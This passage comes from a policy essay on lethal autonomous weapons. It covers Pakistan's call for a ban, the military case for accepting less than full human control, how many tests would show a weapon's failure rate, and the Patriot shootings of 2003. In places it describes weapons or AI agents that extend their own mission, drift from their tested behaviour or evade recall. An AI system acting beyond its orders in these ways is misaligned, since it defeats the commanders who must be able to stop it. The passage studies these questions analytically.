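- cannot distinguish civilians, or fighters who are wounded or have surrendered, from combatants, or attacks civilian objects indiscriminately;
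- causes unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury;
- cannot take all feasible precautions to protect civilians during an attack;
- causes incidental harm to civilians that exceeds the direct military advantage expected;
- has effects that people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain.

The items on distinction, suffering, precautions and incidental harm largely repeat duties that IHL already imposes on anyone who uses any weapon. The requirement of human control and the ban on effects that people cannot predict, understand and explain go further. This ban would apply even if a human approved every shot. For example, Pakistan's draft might still forbid a weapon whose operator has formal control but fires because the screen shows a tank, without knowing why the software identified it as one.

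Read strictly, the draft's requirement to explain could exclude most modern target recognition, because trained neural networks are as opaque as UNIDIR described. The word "adequately" softens the requirement, but the draft does not say who decides what is adequate. If each army decides for itself, the prohibition becomes as open to interpretation as the American standard of "acceptable levels" of risk.

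Weapons that stay under human control would remain lawful within tight limits. They could not change their situation of use or their targeting parameters without explicit human approval. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Their design would have to limit the area, duration and scale of an attack and make the choice of targets transparent, reliable and predictable. A human would have to be able to interrupt them at every stage.

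Taken literally, the rule about objects would also stop an army from using such weapons against people, since a soldier is not an object. Pakistan does not point this out and may not have intended it, because another item in the same draft requires the weapon to recognise combatants.

Pakistan now requires that a human be able to interrupt an attack, while France does not. Version B of the ceasefire drones fails both governments' tests, because its drones extend their own mission. Version A satisfies the French doctrine centre, which lets a drone that loses its link finish the mission it was given, but it probably fails Pakistan's test, because no human can interrupt the attack from minute 40. Under Pakistan's rule, the drones would have to break off whenever they lost their link, so an army that fights under heavy jamming would give up much of what autonomy offers.

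Pakistan considers national weapons reviews useful but insufficient, because other states cannot verify them. It describes verification as a key ingredient of binding rules but does not propose a method, which is a serious omission for a treaty about software.

### Cheaper wars

Pakistan's first security argument is that leaders hesitate less to start a war when they expect to lose only machines rather than their own soldiers. The 2023 paper adds that weapons outside human control suit anonymous operations and targeted killings on another state's territory, where the victim may not be able to prove who attacked.

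The lawyer Nils Melzer disputed this reasoning at the 2014 meeting. He said that states are already obliged to settle disputes peacefully, and that every means of warfare that lowers the attacker's risk raises the same issue. The first reply is weak, because states may not meet that obligation. His point about risk is strong, since a pilot who flies a drone from another continent is as safe as one whose drone flies itself. But autonomy does allow attacks on a larger scale, because one operator can launch hundreds of drones that need no pilots, even where jamming would ground a remotely piloted aircraft.

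Pakistan's own evidence, its experience of American drone strikes, supports the claim that a state with drones will use them where it would hesitate to send troops. However, Dawn reported in 2013 that Pakistan officially opposed the strikes as an infringement of its sovereignty but was believed to have tacitly approved some of them, so not all of them may have been against its will.

India, Pakistan's rival, has described much the same danger, which gives the argument some credibility. At the 2014 meeting, India warned that LAWS would make the use of force more likely because only a few states would have the advantage, and it called it illogical to think that those states would not use it. Two years later, it saw a "high predisposition towards escalation" if two evenly matched opponents used LAWS. India does not, however, draw Pakistan's conclusion about a treaty.

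### Faster crises

Pakistan also argues, in its 2025 submission, that once shooting has started, war at "machine speed" takes away the time leaders need to find out what happened, telephone the other side and decide not to retaliate. Commanders may also trust a machine's recommendation more than they should, a habit known as automation bias. In its 2023 paper, Pakistan said the result could be a spiral of reprisals.

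This worry remains even if the control objection fails. Suppose an army launches 300 drones in a night, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking something outside its orders. A commander would probably accept that failure rate, but it can be far too high for two governments trying to contain a crisis. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack that night is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent, and a single hit on the wrong headquarters could widen the war. Drones that share software also tend to make the same mistakes, so real errors might come less often but several at once.

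In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody has blamed an autonomous weapon, so the accident is not evidence of how often such weapons would fail. The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan protested but did not retaliate, because the people deciding how to respond had time to think and the two countries were not already at war. Pakistan fears a similar error in the middle of a battle, when software may already be responding to the last attack.

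Pakistan does not mention that the loss of a machine creates less pressure for revenge than the death of a pilot. A government that wants to step back may find it easier when both sides have lost only hardware. Unmanned weapons might therefore make small clashes more common but also easier to stop, and Pakistan offers no evidence on which effect is larger.

### Nuclear entanglement

Conventional and nuclear forces are entangled when they share bases, radars, missiles or command posts, so an attack on one may also damage the other or look like the start of an attack on it. Pakistan warns that automated responses in a tense nuclear region can worsen this entanglement. It also worries about AI that sifts surveillance data. A state that thinks it has located all of its rival's nuclear weapons may be tempted to destroy them first, and the software may have given it false confidence.

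A commander might send a drone to hunt air-defence radars, intending only to clear a path for aircraft. The radar it destroys might also protect an airfield where the other side keeps nuclear bombers. Officers there would see their defences disappear and have minutes to judge whether a strike on the bombers was coming. If they decided that it was, they might disperse the bombers or prepare to use them, and the first side would then detect this.

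The drone in this example did what its commander ordered. Much of the nuclear danger that Pakistan describes comes from weapons that obey orders, so a treaty that banned only weapons outside human control would not remove that danger. Pakistan seems to recognise this. It complained in 2016 that the CCW might be neglecting security, and it now wants the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva, to take up military AI as well. It proposes that the Conference's members commit to keeping human judgement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, ban the use of AI to target nuclear command and communications systems or manipulate their data, and restrain AI that could launch pre-emptive strikes.

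Pakistan has more at stake in this than most states. Its conventional forces are smaller than India's, and it relies on nuclear weapons, which it has never promised not to use first, to make up the difference. AI that helped India find and destroy those weapons would hurt Pakistan badly. Wareham reported that Pakistan told the 2014 meeting that counter-measures against LAWS could include nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Pakistan may well be motivated partly by a wish to ban its stronger rival's advantage, but nuclear escalation would be as dangerous for India, whose cities are within reach of Pakistani missiles.

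### The warning at the end of the working paper

Pakistan calls for a ban, but its 2023 paper ends by warning that if states fail to agree on rules, they will be obliged to defend themselves against their perceived adversaries with "the capabilities at their disposal". Seven months later, in the First Committee, Pakistan repeated the warning about states "faced with existing asymmetries".

The phrase could mean that Pakistan will build its own autonomous weapons, or that a weaker state will respond with whatever weapons it already has, including nuclear ones. The reference to asymmetries and the 2014 remark both support the second reading, but the wording doesn't commit Pakistan to either course.

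Pakistan could intend to build the weapons without contradicting its security argument for a ban. Two rivals might each prefer, in order, to be the only one with the weapons, for neither to have them, for both to have them, and to face them unarmed. Each then does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm, although both would have preferred that neither did. A state in this position can sincerely want a ban while planning to arm without one. It also has good reason to insist on verification, since either side would gain by cheating.

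A military persuaded by the control objection would not want a weapon that might ignore its orders, even if its enemy had one, and would think the enemy had made a mistake in buying it. The warning makes sense only if someone's autonomous weapons are useful enough to fear.

The legal and moral parts of Pakistan's case fit the warning less well. Pakistan has called LAWS unethical "by nature" and argues that a weapon outside human control already breaches IHL. A rival's breach would not make Pakistan's own use lawful or ethical. Pakistan could avoid this problem by building only autonomous weapons that remain under human control, or by responding with other arms, but it has not said it would limit itself to these options. It did not promise in the 2023 paper or the 2025 submission to forgo prohibited weapons while others keep them. France, by contrast, renounced fully autonomous weapons before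 persuading anyone else to do so.

### Pakistan's drones and the fighting of May 2025

In 2013 Pakistan spoke as a likely target. Wareham noted that the written version of Aftab's speech described developing countries as those "who may not have access to this technology", but that Aftab left out the phrase when she spoke. Pakistan soon had armed drones. In September 2015 its army announced that a Burraq, a Pakistani-built drone that an operator flies remotely, had killed three militants in North Waziristan, inside Pakistan.

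That strike fits poorly with Pakistan's 2016 speech, which condemned armed drones in broad terms. It fits better with the speeches of 2014 and 2017, which focused mainly on strikes across a border without permission. A person chose the target in each of these cases, so Pakistan did not use the kind of weapon it wanted to ban.

The fighting with India in May 2025 is more relevant. Arab News reported that Asif cited it in the Security Council that September as a case of autonomous munitions in use. In October, at the General Assembly's eightieth session, Pakistan said that one nuclear-armed state had used "autonomous loitering munitions" against another, and called this a "sobering milestone". Both statements are Pakistan's claims about India's weapons. In the October speech, Pakistan did not name a model or give evidence of how the munitions found their targets.

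During the fighting, Pakistan's army said it had shot down Israeli-made Harops launched by India. India's military said Pakistan had sent about 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in a single night, and that the wreckage appeared to include Songars, an armed Turkish drone that an operator normally controls. Each army had reasons to exaggerate what it had faced. The number of drones also doesn't show how autonomous they were, since a drone that flies itself to a set of coordinates has not selected a target.

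The Harop is the most likely match for Pakistan's description. It can home in on a radar's signal by itself, or an operator can watch through its camera, pick a target and call off the attack. It meets Pakistan's definition of an autonomous weapon only in the first mode, because it then selects and engages the radar alone. Pakistan has not shown which mode India used, and a wrecked Harop looks the same either way. In its October speech, Pakistan called the use of such munitions a milestone but did not mention the drones it had launched itself or how they chose what to hit.

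## The opposing case: commanders already accept less than full control

In practice, control is a matter of degree, though the control objection assumes that a commander either has it or lacks it. Nobody can recall an artillery shell. A fire-and-forget missile steers itself after launch, so the crew can turn away at once. A patrol out of radio contact may keep following an order that headquarters would have cancelled days ago. In all these cases the commander exercises control beforehand, by choosing where, when and at what to fire, or whom to send and with what instructions.

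Landmines are an even stronger counterexample to the objection. A buried mine has no link to an operator and can remain active for years, yet armies have laid mines in huge numbers because they know what a mine does and where they put it. A weapon can therefore be useful to an army that cannot stop it.

France accepted part of this reasoning in 2016, when it pointed to a commander's judgement before launch. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* concludes that the targeting process, from planning an attack to assessing its results, is one way for people to keep "relative control".

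The longer a weapon stays active, the more a commander loses by being unable to recall it. Suppose that in any given hour there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ceasefire or other event that would make the commander want to call off the attack. For a shell that spends 30 seconds in the air, the chance of such an event during the flight is about 1 in 120,000. For the ceasefire drones, which search for two hours, it is about 1 in 500. For a drone that waits over an enemy airfield for 30 days, it is 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 51 percent. Armies that use shells and missiles already accept less than full control, but that doesn't settle how much less they should accept, and they can consistently reject the month-long drone.

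### Jammed links

When jamming cuts a remotely flown drone's link, the drone must return, circle, crash or carry on by itself. Heins (2018), a US Air Force major, writes in *Letting Go of the Loop*, a Naval War College student paper, that an enemy can also use the link to track or hack the aircraft. If an army fields only drones that stop when they lose their link, an enemy with a good jammer decides when the army's attacks end. Commanders lose control in that case too, and many would think it worse than letting the drone carry on by itself.

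Heins suggests that a commander might still be able to recall a weapon if it carried a passive antenna that listens for an abort code. The antenna never transmits, so it does not give away the weapon's position. But the enemy can jam the signal, so the commander cannot be sure of stopping the weapon.

### Attacks too fast for people

Suppose ten missiles approach a ship together at 300 metres a second. They cover the last three kilometres in ten seconds, so an operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve only two. Navies dealt with this problem long before modern AI. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rotary cannon that protects ships, can identify, select and destroy an incoming missile with no human involvement. A sailor can intervene, but the most important decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode.

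Large numbers of attackers make the problem worse. At the 2016 CCW meeting, China asked how anyone could face tens of thousands of LAWS, and Dan Saxon of Leiden University answered that no human or machine interface could. Heins cites a smaller attack in January 2018, when 13 drones carrying explosives attacked two Russian bases in Syria and three of them exploded when they hit the ground. He calculates that 1,300 drones would have caused 300 explosions at the same rate. This is a good argument for fast automatic defences but a poor one for attack drones that nobody can stop, because a thousand drones flying to fixed coordinates could do the same damage without choosing any targets.

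Speed therefore justifies less autonomy than jamming does. A gun that defends a ship must fire within seconds, but when a drone searches a valley for two hours, an operator usually has time to approve a strike if the link works. Heins replies that an enemy that automates killing could decide faster than American commanders can react, which would force the United States to do the same. This argument depends on rivalry, so it would apply even to a weapon that both armies would rather not have.

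Even Jeangène Vilmer, who called fully autonomous weapons useless, proposed a code that would have allowed armies to use LAWS, but only where people cannot decide for themselves, for example because time is short or communications have failed.

### Heins's case for giving up some control

Military writers distinguish three positions for the human operator. An operator "in the loop" must approve each action, and one "on the loop" can intervene but need not. When the operator is "off the loop", human control is neither necessary nor possible for at least part of the mission once someone has set it. Heins argues that American commanders must accept some off-the-loop weapons to keep their military advantage. He likens commanders who refuse them to the European generals who clung to their old idea of war until they met massed machine guns in the First World War.

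He denies that this means losing control in the military sense. His model is mission command, in which a senior officer explains the task and its purpose, and subordinates use their own judgement when something unexpected happens. A lieutenant sent to blow up a bridge might find the enemy has already destroyed it and decide to guard the nearby ford instead. This departs from the order but does what the senior officer wanted.

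Heins says autonomous weapons must work in this way. That is a demanding standard, because the lieutenant knows why the bridge mattered, while a program that recognises tanks may contain nothing about why the commander wants them destroyed. The British definition required this kind of understanding, and McKendrick doubted that any existing system had it. Software has improved greatly since she and Heins wrote in 2018, but an army would still need evidence that a weapon could interpret an order as a good lieutenant does.

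Heins also concedes much to the control objection. He writes that no weapon can succeed unless its users are confident that it is "effective and controllable". He wants armies to start with defensive systems and to watch how learning systems behave, because nobody can deduce their behavior from their components. He recommends that the United States support a ban on offensive autonomous weapons while continuing research so that it could respond if another country used them. Heins was giving his own views, and he admitted that much of what people expect of LAWS in battle was still speculation.

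### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Heins thought its requirement for human supervision was incompatible with a battlefield full of jamming. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reads the 2012 text differently, pointing out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

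The main rule in the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, kept in the 2023 revision, is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule requires "judgment" rather than "control", it allows a weapon that a commander considers carefully before launch but cannot control afterwards, as with a shell. The policy also limits the time and area of an engagement, but it allows for the loss of a communications link, because a weapon that cannot stay within those limits may end the engagement by itself instead of asking an operator.

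One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, requires the department to be able to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. This principle is harder to reconcile with a weapon that is out of contact. Under jamming, the commander of version A of the ceasefire drones could not disengage or deactivate them. CSIS is right that nobody has to approve each shot, but Heins had reason to think that the policy assumes a working link.

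Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, at two stages:

- Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

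A weapon goes back through both stages if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. This rule applies to a software update that turns one kind of weapon into another, but it works only if officials recognise the change, as in France.

The exemptions largely follow the argument from speed. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles can skip the senior review if they fire at objects rather than people. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. Version A of the ceasefire drones would need both approvals, because it hunts tanks and does not defend anything.

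Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the review process, but no major new limits on development. The Pentagon asks for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and has a procedure for deciding when it has enough. The directive is evidence that a rational army can accept some weapons it cannot guarantee to control.

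### The directive in 2026

The January 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. Tan described the update as pending on 24 July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no reliable public report of a new version had appeared by early December.

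The White House asked for an update ensuring the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The Pentagon could loosen many rules under that wording, but it would struggle to justify a weapon that set its own mission.

Congress has considered stricter rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law and spell out what human judgement requires, including operator supervision, a way to stop the system and a fail-safe for manual control (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Read strictly, these requirements could exclude version A whenever the enemy jams its link. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by the autumn, according to War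 on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

Officials may not always know how much control they will keep. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials building ten military AI weapons and tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is tiny and includes projects at an early stage, but officials who expected to keep tight control would probably have known.

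### "Every human is a wild card"

Canada and Poland told the 2016 CCW meeting that the risk of something getting out of control is part of all human action. Neha Jain of the University of Minnesota said that "every human is a wild card", and armies accept this each time they send a soldier into battle. Soldiers panic, misread maps and sometimes murder prisoners. Armies deploy them without a guarantee that they will stay under control, so on this view armies should not demand that guarantee from a machine.

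People often reply that an army can punish a soldier but not a machine. The threat of punishment helps keep soldiers within their orders when no officer is watching. But a drone attack on a bus would be an error, and punishment does little to prevent honest mistakes by people either. This reply supports the accountability objection much more than the control objection.

Soldiers can also refuse unlawful orders. That is a strong moral reason to prefer them to machines, but it makes them harder to control than a machine that cannot refuse.

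Human judgement does help a commander when the person on the spot knows something that headquarters does not. At the 2016 meeting, the American analyst Paul Scharre gave the example of Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the Soviet early-warning satellites on 26 September 1983. The system reported five American missiles. Petrov sensed a false alarm and correctly reported it as one. But people who are out of contact can also fail in the way a drone would. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, kept fighting the Second World War on a Philippine island until 1974, when his former commander came to relieve him of duty.

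A better reply to Jain is that copies of one program can all fail together. Heins counts uniformity as an advantage, because every machine performs equally well after training and engineers can correct all of them at once. But suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones a night, and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, about ten drones go wrong each night, and seldom more than 20, so the army can plan for them. Now suppose all the drones share a flaw that makes them attack the wrong targets in a certain kind of weather, which occurs one night in a hundred, and that they make no errors on other nights. The average number of errors is the same, but 1,000 errors in one night could lose the army a war.

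Real drones would fall somewhere between these extremes because each would have a different view. An army could reduce the danger by buying software from several makers or by launching drones in small groups. It could also correct every copy of the software the next morning, which it could never do with soldiers. Jain is right that armies accept unpredictable subordinates, but those subordinates mostly fail one at a time.

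### Governments that want to keep the option

The United States told the 2016 meeting that IHL does not prohibit autonomy and that autonomy could often improve respect for the law. It now puts more weight on speed and competition. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026 describes a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

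In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The dispute shows that the Pentagon wants to decide for itself how to use the technology, but not that it has decided to field weapons it cannot control.

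Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command is similarly ambiguous. A memorandum of 30 September set a target date of 1 October 2027 for establishing it, and the Army then ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's approved mission, which is largely about building cheap unmanned systems quickly, and such systems may still have operators.

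Russia said in 2016 that it wanted only discussion and might leave the Geneva talks if they moved towards a binding text. In 2017 it argued that states knew too little to ban weapons that did not yet exist, and that nobody had properly defined "meaningful human control". Heins took this as an open declaration that Russia would disregard any ban. He also cited a Russian arms maker's claim to have built an automated gun that uses a neural network, but he could find nothing more about its promised unveiling.

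In 2016, 11 states, including Israel, Russia and the United States, described their procedures for the legal review of weapons. A government that relies on national review can approve an autonomous weapon without anyone else's agreement. India brought up the risk of arms races at the 2016 meeting, but according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, India and China were the only states that did not accept a duty to check new weapons against international humanitarian law before developing or using them.

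Statements by Russia, Israel and India in 2016 and 2017 are weak evidence of how they would argue in 2026, because positions on this subject can change quickly. According to Heins, China called for a ban in 2016 but was advocating "responsible use" by late 2017.

### How much of the case answers France

Most of the opposing case is against the claim that no rational army would field a weapon it could not guarantee to control, which is broader than the one France makes. Shells, mines, Phalanx guns and soldiers are enough to refute the broader claim. France's Defense Ethics Committee, however, accepts weapons that choose their own targets within a framework set by the command, and the French doctrine centre lets a drone that loses its link finish its last mission. Heins's off-the-loop weapons also start with a mission set by a person, so many of them would be partially autonomous in French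 terms.

The opposing case weakens the French definition of 2016, which centred on the weapon having no link to its commanders. Mines show that a weapon with no link can still be useful if its owner can predict what it will do. France's argument is stronger under the Committee's definition of 2021, which depends on whether the weapon can change its own limits. A shell cannot do that, a Phalanx gun is not meant to, and the American directive does not allow a weapon to go beyond its commander's intended limits on its own.

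Mission command is the part of the opposing case that applies to France's position. Armies want a lieutenant sent to guard a bridge to guard the ford instead if the bridge is gone, even though nobody ordered it. If a machine could depart from its orders as reliably in its commander's interest, a weapon that changed its own mission would have an obvious military use, and France could base its refusal of such weapons only on law, ethics and its constitution.

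## Can control of an autonomous weapon be guaranteed?

How closely a machine would have to match that lieutenant depends on what an army means by a guarantee. The strictest meaning is certainty that the weapon will never act outside its orders. A weaker one is a proven failure rate, where tests have shown that the weapon goes wrong less often than a stated limit, such as once in 10,000 missions. An army could also settle for containment, which keeps the harm within known limits even when the weapon goes wrong.

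No weapon offers certainty, because rifles jam, shells fall short and soldiers misunderstand orders. Even Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a legal duty of human control, does not ask for "absolute control". Its *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) points out that people who use existing weapons are already unsure exactly what will happen.

Even a rifle cannot be controlled with certainty, so a reasonable standard of control for autonomous weapons has to require either a proven low failure rate or containment, meaning a limit on where the weapon can do harm. A weapon can have either without the other. A long-range drone with an excellent test record might still fail and hit something 200 km from its target. A drone with ten minutes of fuel, used over a stretch of sea closed to civilian shipping, might misidentify one ship in three and still endanger nobody outside that stretch.

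### How many tests it takes

Suppose that a weapon has the same probability p of failing on every mission, independently of the others. The probability of n missions without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If n trials produce no failures, testers can reject with 95 percent confidence any value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is less than 0.05. The upper limit on p is therefore the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small. At that confidence level, 300 trials without a failure show a failure rate below about 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials, or 600 days of testing at 50 missions a day.

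Weapons that meet the limit often fail this test. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To give it a 90 percent chance of passing, testers need to run about 270,000 trials and allow up to 18 failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, plans tests this way, with separate limits on the two kinds of statistical error.

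Airliners need far better evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, for the first failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood found that science can justify only "relatively modest" claims about software.

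A modest claim about control may be enough for a weapon. An army that launches 1,000 drones a night, with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, would average less than one failure every ten nights, which many commanders would accept.

Testers need fewer trials if they have other evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a statistical method that combines earlier confidence in a self-driving car with new test results and makes cautious assumptions wherever the earlier evidence is vague. The method could reduce testing to a feasible amount, but only if engineers already have fairly high confidence in the car.

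*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that an airliner might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Regulators at first need confidence only in a small fleet for perhaps six months. A clean record over that period then supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six. An army could introduce drones in the same way, although years of peacetime flights are poor evidence of how the drones will behave in a war.

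Repairs complicate the count of trial days, because a corrected program is a new program. Butler and Finelli describe a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98 percent to below 0.1 percent between the removal of its first bug and its sixth. Progress then slows, because rarer bugs take longer to appear in testing. An army that updates its drones' software every month cannot complete 600 days of trials on one version.

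### Why war breaks the test conditions

The 3/n limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 1 percent of the 30,000 clean trials took place in snow, the army has 300 clean trials in snow, which show only that the failure rate there is below 1 in 100. The failure rate in a winter war could therefore be 100 times the overall limit of 1 in 10,000. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing tests often do not match the conditions in which the system will work.

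The trials also have to be independent. A thousand simulated flights over one valley, with only the light changed, provide much less evidence than a thousand flights over different valleys. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for dependence between trials with a model in which the chance of a failure can depend on whether the previous run failed.

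Armies cannot list everything a drone will see in battle. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a system can work as a prototype in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes an image classifier that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but not in unusual ones, such as a bus on its side. Vision software has improved a great deal since 2019, and engineers can add overturned buses to the training data, but they can do this only for situations they think of.

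Enemy deception makes test statistics even less reliable than unfamiliar ground does. Random trials estimate how often a weapon will fail by chance, but an enemy looks for ways to make it fail. If one pattern of paint in 10,000 makes the software mistake a tank for a lorry, testers trying random patterns will rarely see it, but an enemy who discovers it will paint it on every tank. Testers can hire people to attack the system and can repair the faults they find. However many of those attacks fail, though, the 3/n limit does not apply to how often a cleverer attacker might succeed.

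Weapons that keep learning after release pose a different problem, because they may no longer behave like the version the army tested. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 240 documented test practices, shows that this problem can extend to AI agents. These are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, an agent capability that will search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

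Richard and colleagues found eight assumptions behind the established test methods, including that behaviour is repeatable, that evidence stays current and that the system's objective does not shift. All eight are less reliable for AI agents. An agent with a memory, for example, changes from one week to the next even if nobody updates it. The study includes no field trial. It also leaves out conventional machine learning, so it is better evidence about software that plans and advises than about a drone that only recognises tanks.

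Errors can also build up between parts that each work well. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its chance of completing a 20-step task without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. Richard and colleagues add that programs that each give a valid answer can still conflict when combined. An army can test its own systems together, at some expense, but it cannot test them with the enemy's.

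*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon's core documents on buying software are less specific about how to accept a system whose performance varies by chance or with its surroundings. American rules leave some of this to supplementary guidance.

Armies may also skip tests they could run. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses Israel of using undertested AI to recommend targets in Gaza, and criticises one analysis that ignored dead phones and children who had no phone. The paper argues for stricter standards, and the systems it describes advised people rather than firing by themselves.

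### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Armies rarely publish failure rates for autonomous weapons in the field, but several inquiries examined the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how it works in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

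Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, but the Patriot operates much lower, in crowded airspace.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered those from all over the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's "friend or foe" radio signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

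The battery crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

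Hawley writes that commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile was fired. The rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile at the end of the track but detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot.

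An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight, since the officer had done what the Army trained him to do. People had a chance to prevent each shooting and did not take it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, considered these errors in light of the scale of the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully. The 60 or so Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere.

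An army that asks for a proven failure rate has to specify the denominator, because the choice makes a large difference. The Patriot's two wrong shootings in 41,000 sorties give a rate of about 1 in 20,000. Even on the generous assumption that the sorties were independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit is about 1 in 6,500, so this record would not prove a rate below 1 in 10,000. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is a rate of 18 percent per engagement.

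The inquiries disagreed about the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley thought that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds, and that a badly trained crew leaves an automated system in charge in practice. He wanted longer and harder training, with trust in the system built through experience. The Army admitted a training problem. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), it said in a briefing that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had weakened.

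After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that the order in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. This supports the control objection, since commanders gave up most of the use of a weapon they no longer trusted. But they had already fielded the Patriot, and they kept and improved it. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

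People make the same kind of mistake without an automatic mode. In 1994, American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, and one investigation counted 130 human errors, according to Technology and Society. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025).

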